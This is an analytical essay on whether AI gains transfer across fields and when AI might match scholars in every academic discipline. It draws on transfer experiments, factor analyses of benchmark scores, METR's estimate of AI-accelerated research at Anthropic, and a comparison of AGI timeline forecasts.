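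How far AI progress extends to hard-to-check tasks probably depends on why they are hard to check. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* objects to treating all such tasks as one group, and a reader commenting on it predicts that AI will take over tasks that are merely expensive to check well before the rest. A trial of a new diet is expensive, but most nutritionists would accept the result of a good one, so faster and cheaper trials would give models results to learn from. Historians, however, disagree about what an account of a riot should illuminate, so more money would not settle which of two well-documented accounts is more illuminating.

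## Whether gains in one field carry over to others

A field with no reliable way to check answers could still benefit from progress in fields that have one. If practice on proofs also made a model better at history, companies wouldn't need an answer key for history. Researchers call this transfer, when training or progress in one field improves performance on tasks in another.

Gains in one field can carry over to others in four ways. A model may learn a skill in one subject and use it in another, for example if practice at proofs makes it more careful with legal arguments. Its scores in every subject may depend on a single general ability, so that improving this ability raises them all. It may also use one field's tools in another, for example by writing code to analyse genes or using Lean to check a theorem in economics. Finally, AI may speed up AI research, so that better models arrive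 sooner in every field.

If skills carry over only between similar subjects, progress in mathematics will do little to improve AI's work in neglected subjects such as Hittite grammar. A more general ability would improve that work too, even if no company ever considered those subjects.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that test a model on other subjects before and after training it on one. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. They trained one copy on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, with a program rewarding correct final answers, and another on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with rewards from a second model that predicts which replies people prefer.

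| Score (%) | Before training | After mathematics | After chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Practice on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although hardly any of the problems involved programming. It made no difference to the science score. Chat practice raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics practice did. It may also have helped a little in science, but this version of GPQA, the science test, has only 198 questions, so a gain of under six points could be luck.

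The Arena-Hard score is the share of comparisons in which a judging model preferred the reply to one from an early version of GPT-4. Mathematics practice raised this score a lot, but much less than chat practice did. The gains from mathematics practice in programming and chat may come partly from learning to finish and present an answer properly. Yin and colleagues ruled out this explanation for mathematics, where under 2% of the original model's answers had sound reasoning but a badly formatted result.

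Yin and colleagues also switched the rewards. When the preference model scored replies to mathematics problems, the Arena-Hard score rose only to 65.8%, compared with 73.7% when it scored replies to questions from many subjects. Good replies to a mathematics problem differ little from one another, so the model being trained could learn little from the preference model's scores. A historian's essay has more in common with the chat requests in Arena-Hard, which suggests that training on mathematics problems is a poor substitute for training on open-ended work.

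The results also depend on which model is trained. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two larger models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, using the group-relative method with 16 attempts per problem. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many tests of coding, knowledge, planning and general skills, one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not everything else.

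Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. Training makes a model favour strategies that worked on the practice problems, and this preference spreads to other questions in proportion to how closely they resemble those problems. With two strategies, A and B, their result simplifies to

new odds of A over B = old odds × *k*ᶜ,

where *k* is the factor by which training raised the odds of A on the practice problems and *c* measures the resemblance. If *c* is 0, nothing changes.

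Suppose a model gets questions about the price of bread before a riot, and at first it is equally likely to calculate or to compare sources. Mathematics practice has multiplied the odds of calculating by 9, and *c* is 0.5. The new odds are 3 to 1, so the model calculates 75% of the time. This helps if the question is how much the price rose. If the question is whether the recorded prices are reliable, the model should compare sources, but it now does so only 25% of the time, down from 50%. The same training can therefore help with one question and harm another in the same field.

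The example is invented, but Cheng and colleagues did find a shift in strategies. After training, Qwen tried an average of 2.66 different strategies per question on a set of 240 questions, down from 3.24. About 13% of its responses used a strategy that the untrained model had not tried in 16 attempts. Some of these may have been new to the model, and others just rare.

Other experiments gave conflicting results on which subjects benefit. *When Domains Interact* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base after group-relative training on four kinds of problem. Mathematics scores rose whichever kind the model was trained on, and science scores rose somewhat, but logic and puzzle scores hardly changed unless it was trained on those subjects. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), however, training on mathematics raised the average puzzle score from about 9% to between 21% and 24%. It also made the model worse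 at coding, which is the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open models that were strong in mathematics and found that the gains carried over to other areas in some models but not in others.

One explanation is that practice mostly brings out knowledge that a model already has. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) finds that mathematics, code and science gained most from practice in other areas, and suggests that this is because these subjects are common in the text models are first trained on. Tasks involving logic, simulations or tables gained little. Within mathematics and coding, the easier tests benefited more readily. If so, better reasoning should help a model more with the causes of the First World War, which many texts discuss, than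 with Ming tax registers.

### A general ability behind the scores

Researchers look for a general ability by comparing the scores of many models on many tests. Factor analysis asks whether a few unseen quantities, called factors, could account for the correlations between the tests. With one factor *g*, and all scores in standard deviations from the average, the score of a model on test *j* is

score = *λⱼ* × *g* + *e*,

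where the loading *λⱼ* measures how strongly test *j* depends on *g*, and *e* is whatever is specific to that model and test. If these leftovers are unrelated to one another, the correlation between tests *j* and *k* is *λⱼλₖ*.

Suppose that across many models, the correlation between mathematics and law is 0.72, between mathematics and history 0.63, and between law and history 0.56. A single factor with loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for law and 0.7 for history reproduces all three correlations. The factor explains a share of the variation equal to the average squared loading, (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49)/3, or about 65%.

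Real scores fit this pattern well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation overall and at least 58% on each test (every loading was above 0.76). *AGC-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in creativity, with one factor explaining 81.5% of the variation in 83 models' scores across six domains.

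*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a single strong component in 19 models' scores on five tests, but the correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, was only 0.04. Some correlations in that study rest on as few as five models, so the 0.04 figure may be unreliable.

A July 2026 study of Humanity's Last Exam, the broad academic test, is more useful for comparing disciplines. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analysed 29 models' answers to 428 questions in eight subject areas, including mathematics, biology, and the humanities and social sciences. If each subject required its own ability, a model that got one chemistry question right would be more likely to get others right than its overall ability would predict.

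The questions did not group by subject. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation along the three main dimensions of the answers. Sharma and colleagues simulated 29 models that each had only one ability, and chance alone produced an average of 3.1%. Only a figure above 4.2% would have counted as evidence of separate abilities. They also simulated models with two or three separate abilities. The test detected these abilities 79% of the time when the correlation between them was 0.8, and almost always when they were more distinct.

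A second measure did find differences between subjects. If only one ability mattered, the typical correlation between models' scores in two subjects should have been about 0.68. It was 0.43, and it was that low in only 0.6% of simulations that assumed a single ability. So the ranking of models changes from subject to subject more than it would if only one ability mattered, even though the questions don't form clear groups. A general ability combined with modest strengths and weaknesses in particular subjects would fit both findings.

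The study covered only multiple-choice questions without images, about a fifth of the exam. It also measured the strongest models least precisely, because few questions distinguished between them.

### Why correlated scores don't prove transfer

A general factor may exist without any transfer between subjects. Larger models usually train on more text about everything. Suppose a company gives its larger models more mathematics books and also more history books. The larger models will then score higher in both subjects, even if reading mathematics does nothing for a model's history. If a model's mathematics score is *s* + *u* and its history score is *s* + *v*, where *s* reflects the company's total effort and *u* and *v* are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the scores is

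Var(*s*) / (Var(*s*) + Var(*u*)).

If total effort accounts for three quarters of the variation in each subject, the correlation between the mathematics and history scores is 0.75. Extra practice in mathematics would raise only *u* and would not change the history score.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the number of parameters explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor. Some of the rest may come from better data, more computing power and newer training methods, which tend to arrive together and can each raise many scores at once. Factor analysis can't separate these causes from transfer, but a controlled experiment can, because it changes only the training in one subject.

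Factor analysis also doesn't account for how high the scores are. If three models score 70%, 80% and 90% in mathematics, and 7%, 8% and 9% at interpreting tax registers, the correlation is perfect, even though the best model scores only 9% on tax registers. A strong general factor is therefore a good reason to expect that the next model will improve in both subjects, but not that it will match specialists in both.

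### Leaving a subject out of training

Companies occasionally run something close to a direct test of carryover on a large model. The Chinese company Moonshot removed data related to cyberattacks from the text and practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

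After Moonshot removed the hacking data, the model kept 48 of the 57.5 points that the unrestricted version had gained over its predecessor. Measured in log-odds, it kept about 73% of the improvement. Most of the gain must have come from something other than that data, and general programming skill is the obvious candidate. The removed data still mattered, since the model failed twice as often without it (19% against 9.5%).

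The comparison between the two new versions is a fairly clean experiment, but the comparison with the predecessor is less so because Moonshot changed much else between models. Its filter may also have missed some hacking material. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training the earlier Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, and such outputs could pass on hacking skills without looking like hacking data. Hacking is also very close to programming, since finding a flaw in software requires understanding the software. It is much less clear that programming would help a model date a medieval charter.

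It is harder to tell whether the successful protein designs from GPT-6 show transfer. GPT-6 is a general-purpose model, but it has almost certainly read a great deal of biology, and specialised models helped it. OpenAI could find out how much of GPT-6's skill at protein design came from other fields by training a version without the protein literature, as Moonshot did with material on hacking.

### Borrowed tools

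Programming is the skill that models transfer most easily between fields. A model that can program can use the same skill to analyse gene activity for a biologist or simulate a market for an economist. Formal proof has a narrower use. Economic theorists derive conclusions from stated assumptions, so a program like Lean could in principle check their work. For decades, human readers accepted a flawed argument in Tirole's paper on asset bubbles that Lean would have rejected.

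Tools help only with the parts of a field that people can express in the tool's terms. The proof checker Lean could confirm that a conclusion about financial bubbles follows from its assumptions, but not that real investors behave as those assumptions require. Code could tabulate bread prices from a thousand parish records, but it would not settle whether rioters were angry about prices at all. Scholars can use the same tools, so a tool borrowed from another field brings AI closer to them only if models use it better than they do.

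### AI that speeds up AI research

Faster AI research could improve models in many fields even if skills didn't carry over from one subject to another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on this. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

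The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

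The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for a single jump followed by the usual rate of progress.

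Things other than AI assistance can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated by April, and attributed this to models that reason at length before answering. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI assistance played a large part in the faster progress of late 2025.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is much higher than METR's figures. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. But a large gain for individuals is compatible with a small gain for the company. METR (2026) had explored this in July with an economic model of Anthropic's researchers, who were producing about eight times as much code as before. One possibility was that AI had made coding at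 least 23 times faster, but that researchers wrote only eight times as much because extra code was of little use without more of everything else.

Fields that depend on experiments have the same problem in a more severe form. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

Suppose a botanist's project takes a year, with four months of reading, planning and analysis and eight months of growing plants. If AI makes the first part 12 times as fast, the project still takes more than eight months, which is only 1.44 times as fast overall. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the project would be only 1.5 times as fast. Choosing experiments better could help more. If that also halved the growing time, the project would take a little over four months.

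AI and botanists both have to wait for plants to grow, so slow growth doesn't prevent AI from matching botanists. It matters more because it limits the results that models can learn from. Suppose half of AI's progress in botany comes from general improvements to models and half from new experimental data. If the general improvements arrive twice as fast and the data arrive at the old rate, AI's progress in botany would be 1.5 times as fast. Botany would therefore speed up less than AI research unless laboratories sped up too.

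In fields that depend on judgement, it is hard to tell whether a new model is better. Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement. A research team could double its speed on that index without improving a model's interpretation of a diary. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) tries to get around the problem by using citations as the reward when training models to judge and propose research ideas. Citations partly reflect quality, but they can take years to accumulate and they favour fashionable topics, so an excellent study of Ming tax registers may never receive many.

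METR saw no clear evidence of obstacles that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although its view of those obstacles changed several times during the study. People were still doing much of the essential work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

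### The cases for and against broad transfer

The best argument for broad transfer is that models seem to learn something general even from narrow practice. Training on mathematics problems made a small model much better at programming, and training on chat made it better at mathematics. A single factor explains most of the differences between models on many tests, and questions on Humanity's Last Exam don't separate by subject. If companies keep improving that general ability, models should get better at Hittite grammar without being trained on it.

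AI will probably improve in its weaker subjects as it improves in others, but possibly not by enough. Better reasoning can't supply the contents of a tablet that the model has never read. The mathematics practice that helped so much with programming left the science score unchanged. The general factor also describes how models rank against each other, mostly on short questions with known answers. To match scholars in every field, AI has to reach the level of specialists in its weakest subjects, and in some of those it starts a long way below them.

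The best argument against carryover is that gains transfer unreliably even between subjects that look similar. Training on mathematics barely affected logic in one study and made coding worse in another, and the same training had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma. History and philosophy are further from mathematics than logic and coding are, so there seems to be little reason to expect them to benefit.

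This argument relies too heavily on experiments that train small models on one subject at a time, whereas companies can mix subjects. When Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics problems with chat requests and used the preference model for both, the model's mathematics score stayed almost the same and its Arena-Hard score rose from 65.8% to 76.6%. Companies can also train models directly on a subject that doesn't benefit from training on others, and faster AI research should make this cheaper. To study the riot, though, someone would still have to scan the magistrates' letters, and historians would have to spend time judging the models' interpretations of them.

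## Forecasts, and how to reason from uneven progress to a date

Forecasts of human-level AI made in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving. Much of the remaining difference arises because forecasters are predicting different events, and hardly any of them are predicting when AI will match scholars in every academic field.

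### What the forecasters predict

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, or by late 2028 or 2029, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). His definition of AGI, given in January and quoted in Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), is unusually demanding. It requires a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. Such a system would have to think of an important conjecture as well as prove one. As a test, Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Taken literally, his forecast implies that AI will match human scholars in every field, and it goes well beyond that, since almost no living scholar would pass that test.

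Hassabis's date has also moved a lot. In January he thought AGI was five to ten years away, and the middle of his range moved from 2033 to 2029 in nine months. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in April he still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved problems. It also reports that he has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments take AI more seriously. Marcus, a critic of the industry's forecasts, accepts the January definition of AGI and expects no AGI this decade.

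Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, is forecasting a much easier milestone. In November he gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to the news site Digg. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Most people can't do original research, so Minimal AGI could arrive without matching any professor at research.

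The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, makes a forecast closer to the claim about every field. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that an AI company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development.

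A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expects a similar milestone much later. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, gave 80% and 2047.

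These dates are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If it does, the experts give a 25% chance that it will come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, although combining medians in this way is only approximate.

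Anthropic surveyed its staff and US adults about whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In August, 91% of the 1,334 staff who responded expected that it would, compared with 39% of 10,980 US adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The public's figure was 44% in a September survey. One discovery in one field would be enough to make this forecast true. If ten fields each had an independent 21% chance of producing such a discovery, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 91% (1 − 0.79¹⁰), but the chance of all ten succeeding would be about one in six million.

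| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Does it require every academic field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | yes, and more |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | no |
| AI Futures Project | better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | nearly |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050, if before 2100 | nearly, but it can fail at a tenth of the tasks |
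| Anthropic staff | capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% by 2030 | no, one is enough |

Different milestones can't explain the whole gap between forecasts, because the AI Futures Project and the institute's experts are forecasting similar events about two decades apart. The experts answered in April and May, before AI solved the famous mathematical problems of the autumn, and they had to allow for a deliberate slowdown. They were also predicting when a majority of the panel would agree, which could be years after the ability exists. These differences probably account for some of the gap, but the two groups also seem to disagree about the speed of progress.

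Anthropic's surveys show the same disagreement. About a quarter of both staff and the public thought that AI could already design, conduct and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But about 90% of staff expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Anthropic's staff work for a company that benefits from high expectations. Still, inside knowledge or enthusiasm probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because staff rated today's models about as highly as the public did.

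### How past forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that company leaders predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

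| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (AI researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
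| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The mathematics forecast was the worst. The median answer from the more than 1,000 researchers surveyed implied a wait of about 29 years for a milestone that took less than two. Todd did little better, giving it a 7% chance of being reached by the end of 2027.

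Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a separate survey whose median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The same forecasters were about 13 points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on one of hacking. Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. Carlini, in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right. Moving every forecast earlier by a fixed amount would therefore be a poor correction.

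These misses are only weak evidence about fields without benchmarks. Nobody has a record of forecasts for AI progress in Hittite grammar, for example, because there is no benchmark score to forecast. Forecasters were also right about some things that benchmarks don't measure. Most expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had much.

But two of the mistakes Todd identifies could easily recur in other fields. He wasn't sure that the faster progress after 2024 would last, so he forecast a speed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A historian who sees AI score 28% on questions about imperial China could make the second mistake and conclude that reaching 80% will take decades.

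### Why the last field sets the date

AI matches scholars in all fields only when it has matched them in the slowest one. If *T*₁ to *Tₙ* are the dates on which it reaches parity in each of *n* fields, then

date for all fields = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ*).

Suppose there are ten fields, and AI has an 80% chance of matching scholars in each of them by 2030. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that AI matches scholars in all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If AI will match scholars either in all ten or in none, the chance is 80%. With independent outcomes, the chance in each field would have to be about 98% for the chance in all ten to be 80%.

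The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Let *c* be the chance that one common cause settles the matter for every field, and suppose that otherwise the fields are independent. If each field has a chance *p*, then

P(all fields) = *cp* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*.

With *p* = 0.8 and ten fields, the result is 45% if *c* is 0.5 and 73% if *c* is 0.9. Two forecasters who agree on the probability for each field can therefore still disagree widely on the probability for all ten.

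*c* depends heavily on whether gains carry over from one field to another, and also on anything that affects every field at once, such as faster AI research or a pause in development. The strong general factor in models' scores suggests that *c* is well above zero. Obstacles that affect only one field, such as unscanned archives or slow experiments, keep it below one.

The chance that AI will match scholars in every field can't exceed its chance in the least likely field, however strongly the fields are correlated. If AI has a 95% chance in each of nine fields and a 30% chance in Hittite grammar, its chance in all ten is at most 30%. Progress in the other nine can raise that limit only if it carries over and makes success in Hittite grammar more likely.

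The date by which AI matches scholars in every field also depends on how many fields there are and how widely their dates vary. If the dates follow a bell curve and vary independently around a common average, AI matches scholars in the last of ten fields about 1.5 standard deviations after the average date, and in the last of 100 about 2.5 after. That lag is 1.5 to 2.5 years if the standard deviation is one year, and six to ten years if it is four.

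### Unevenness as a short delay

Some evidence suggests that the spread is small. AI has often gone from well below experts to their level within one or two years, and Margondai and colleagues add that it hasn't later lost the lead on tests where this happened. In METR's comparison, computer use was about two years behind science and mathematics questions but improved at a similar rate.

Lifland and colleagues expect an even shorter delay. They think AI could outperform top experts at virtually everything within months of automating AI research. As Zvi explains in *Quickly, There's No Time*, their reasoning is that a superhuman AI researcher would build better AI, which would soon be able to excel in the other fields too. He puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

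How long a weaker field takes to catch up depends on how fast AI improves in that field. Going from 10% to 50% on a test is a gain of 2.2 in log-odds. That takes about five months at FrontierMath's recent rate of 5.5 a year, but about three years at the rate of 0.7 a year on business cases. A delay of a year or two is therefore plausible only if progress in the slower fields speeds up. Automated AI research might speed up progress on business cases, but it would help less with historical research that depends on unopened boxes of sources.

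The short-delay forecasts also change quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace an AI company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because he had reduced the length of task he thought such a system must handle from three years of human work to one. The group changed its forecasts again in November, mainly because METR had estimated a speed-up at Anthropic that had a probability of less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model. The group deserves credit for changing its mind, but a model that gave such a low probability to the estimated speed-up is a shaky basis for a date in 2027.

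### Unevenness as a lasting divide

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how soon society changes will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on AI's ability. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

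If they are right about the chasm, AI progress in fields such as history could fall further behind progress in mathematics every year, and a single date for all fields would make little sense. Their main evidence is the experiment in which experts rejected both machine-learning papers written by AI agents. That result shows a gap, but they would need results from several generations of models to show that it is growing. They plan to repeat the test regularly.

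In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside companies to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in OpenAI's everyday research than benchmark trends imply. Naam adds that the length of task it completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

OpenAI's figures support Naam more clearly on the size of the gap than on its growth. The success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, a gain of about 1.05 in log-odds over seven months, or 1.8 a year. Success rates on METR's software tests would rise about as fast if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months. The comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that performance on real work has stalled while benchmark scores rise.

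Todd, too, had expected a divide between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new insights. AI crossed that divide in mathematics within two years. This is evidence that originality isn't a permanent barrier, but even an original proof can be checked. A lasting divide is more plausible in historical interpretation, where there may be no agreed answer to check against.

### Whether the slowest field matters

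Someone interested in AI's effects may not care when it masters the last field. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths to 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the US economy grows by 15% a year. AI could therefore transform the economy while people still did most cognitive work, without first mastering every academic field. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The paper calculates what would follow from different rates of progress, so it doesn't show which rate is likely.

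The argument works best where the output of different jobs adds up. If AI does nothing for historians, the economy misses out only on the gains in their work. But within a single project, one missing step can block everything else. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* argues that, in automation generally, the practical difference between automating 99.9% of a process and all of it can be vast.

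The slowest field probably matters little to the economy as a whole, but AI must still match scholars in that field before it matches them in every field. A student deciding whether to spend ten years on Hittite needs to know when AI will be good at Hittite, and a GDP forecast doesn't help with that.

### Ability and use

AI can also match experts at a task long before it replaces them. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within about five years computers would read medical scans better than people, and that radiologists would no longer be needed. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation of what went wrong. Faster and cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans instead of employing fewer radiologists. He had also based his idea of the profession on one former student who only interpreted scans and never talked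 to people.

Both mistakes are easy to repeat with scholars. A forecaster who judges historians by their essays overlooks their work in archives and with students. If AI makes systematic reviews much cheaper, researchers may ask for many more of them, and someone will have to choose the question for each one and decide what to do with the answer.

Ordinary workplaces adopt AI slowly. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global PwC survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, estimates that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI, as IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports. But MIT FutureTech found that scientists' use of AI models had grown almost exponentially for more than a decade in nearly every science.

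Scholars may also start using AI before it matches them, so its use in a field doesn't show that it has reached their level. In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a researcher describes spending two days with Claude Fable 5 on a paper in his own area. This saved him several weeks, but he thought the result fell short of what a competent researcher would write, and he spent three more days rewriting it alone. Afterwards he wondered whether his version was better or whether he was just attached to an old-fashioned idea of a good paper.

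The order in which fields adopt AI may therefore differ from the order in which AI masters them. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also ask whether computer simulations or different rules could make testing faster. AI may take longer to match the best philosophers, but no regulator has to approve a philosophy essay before people read it.
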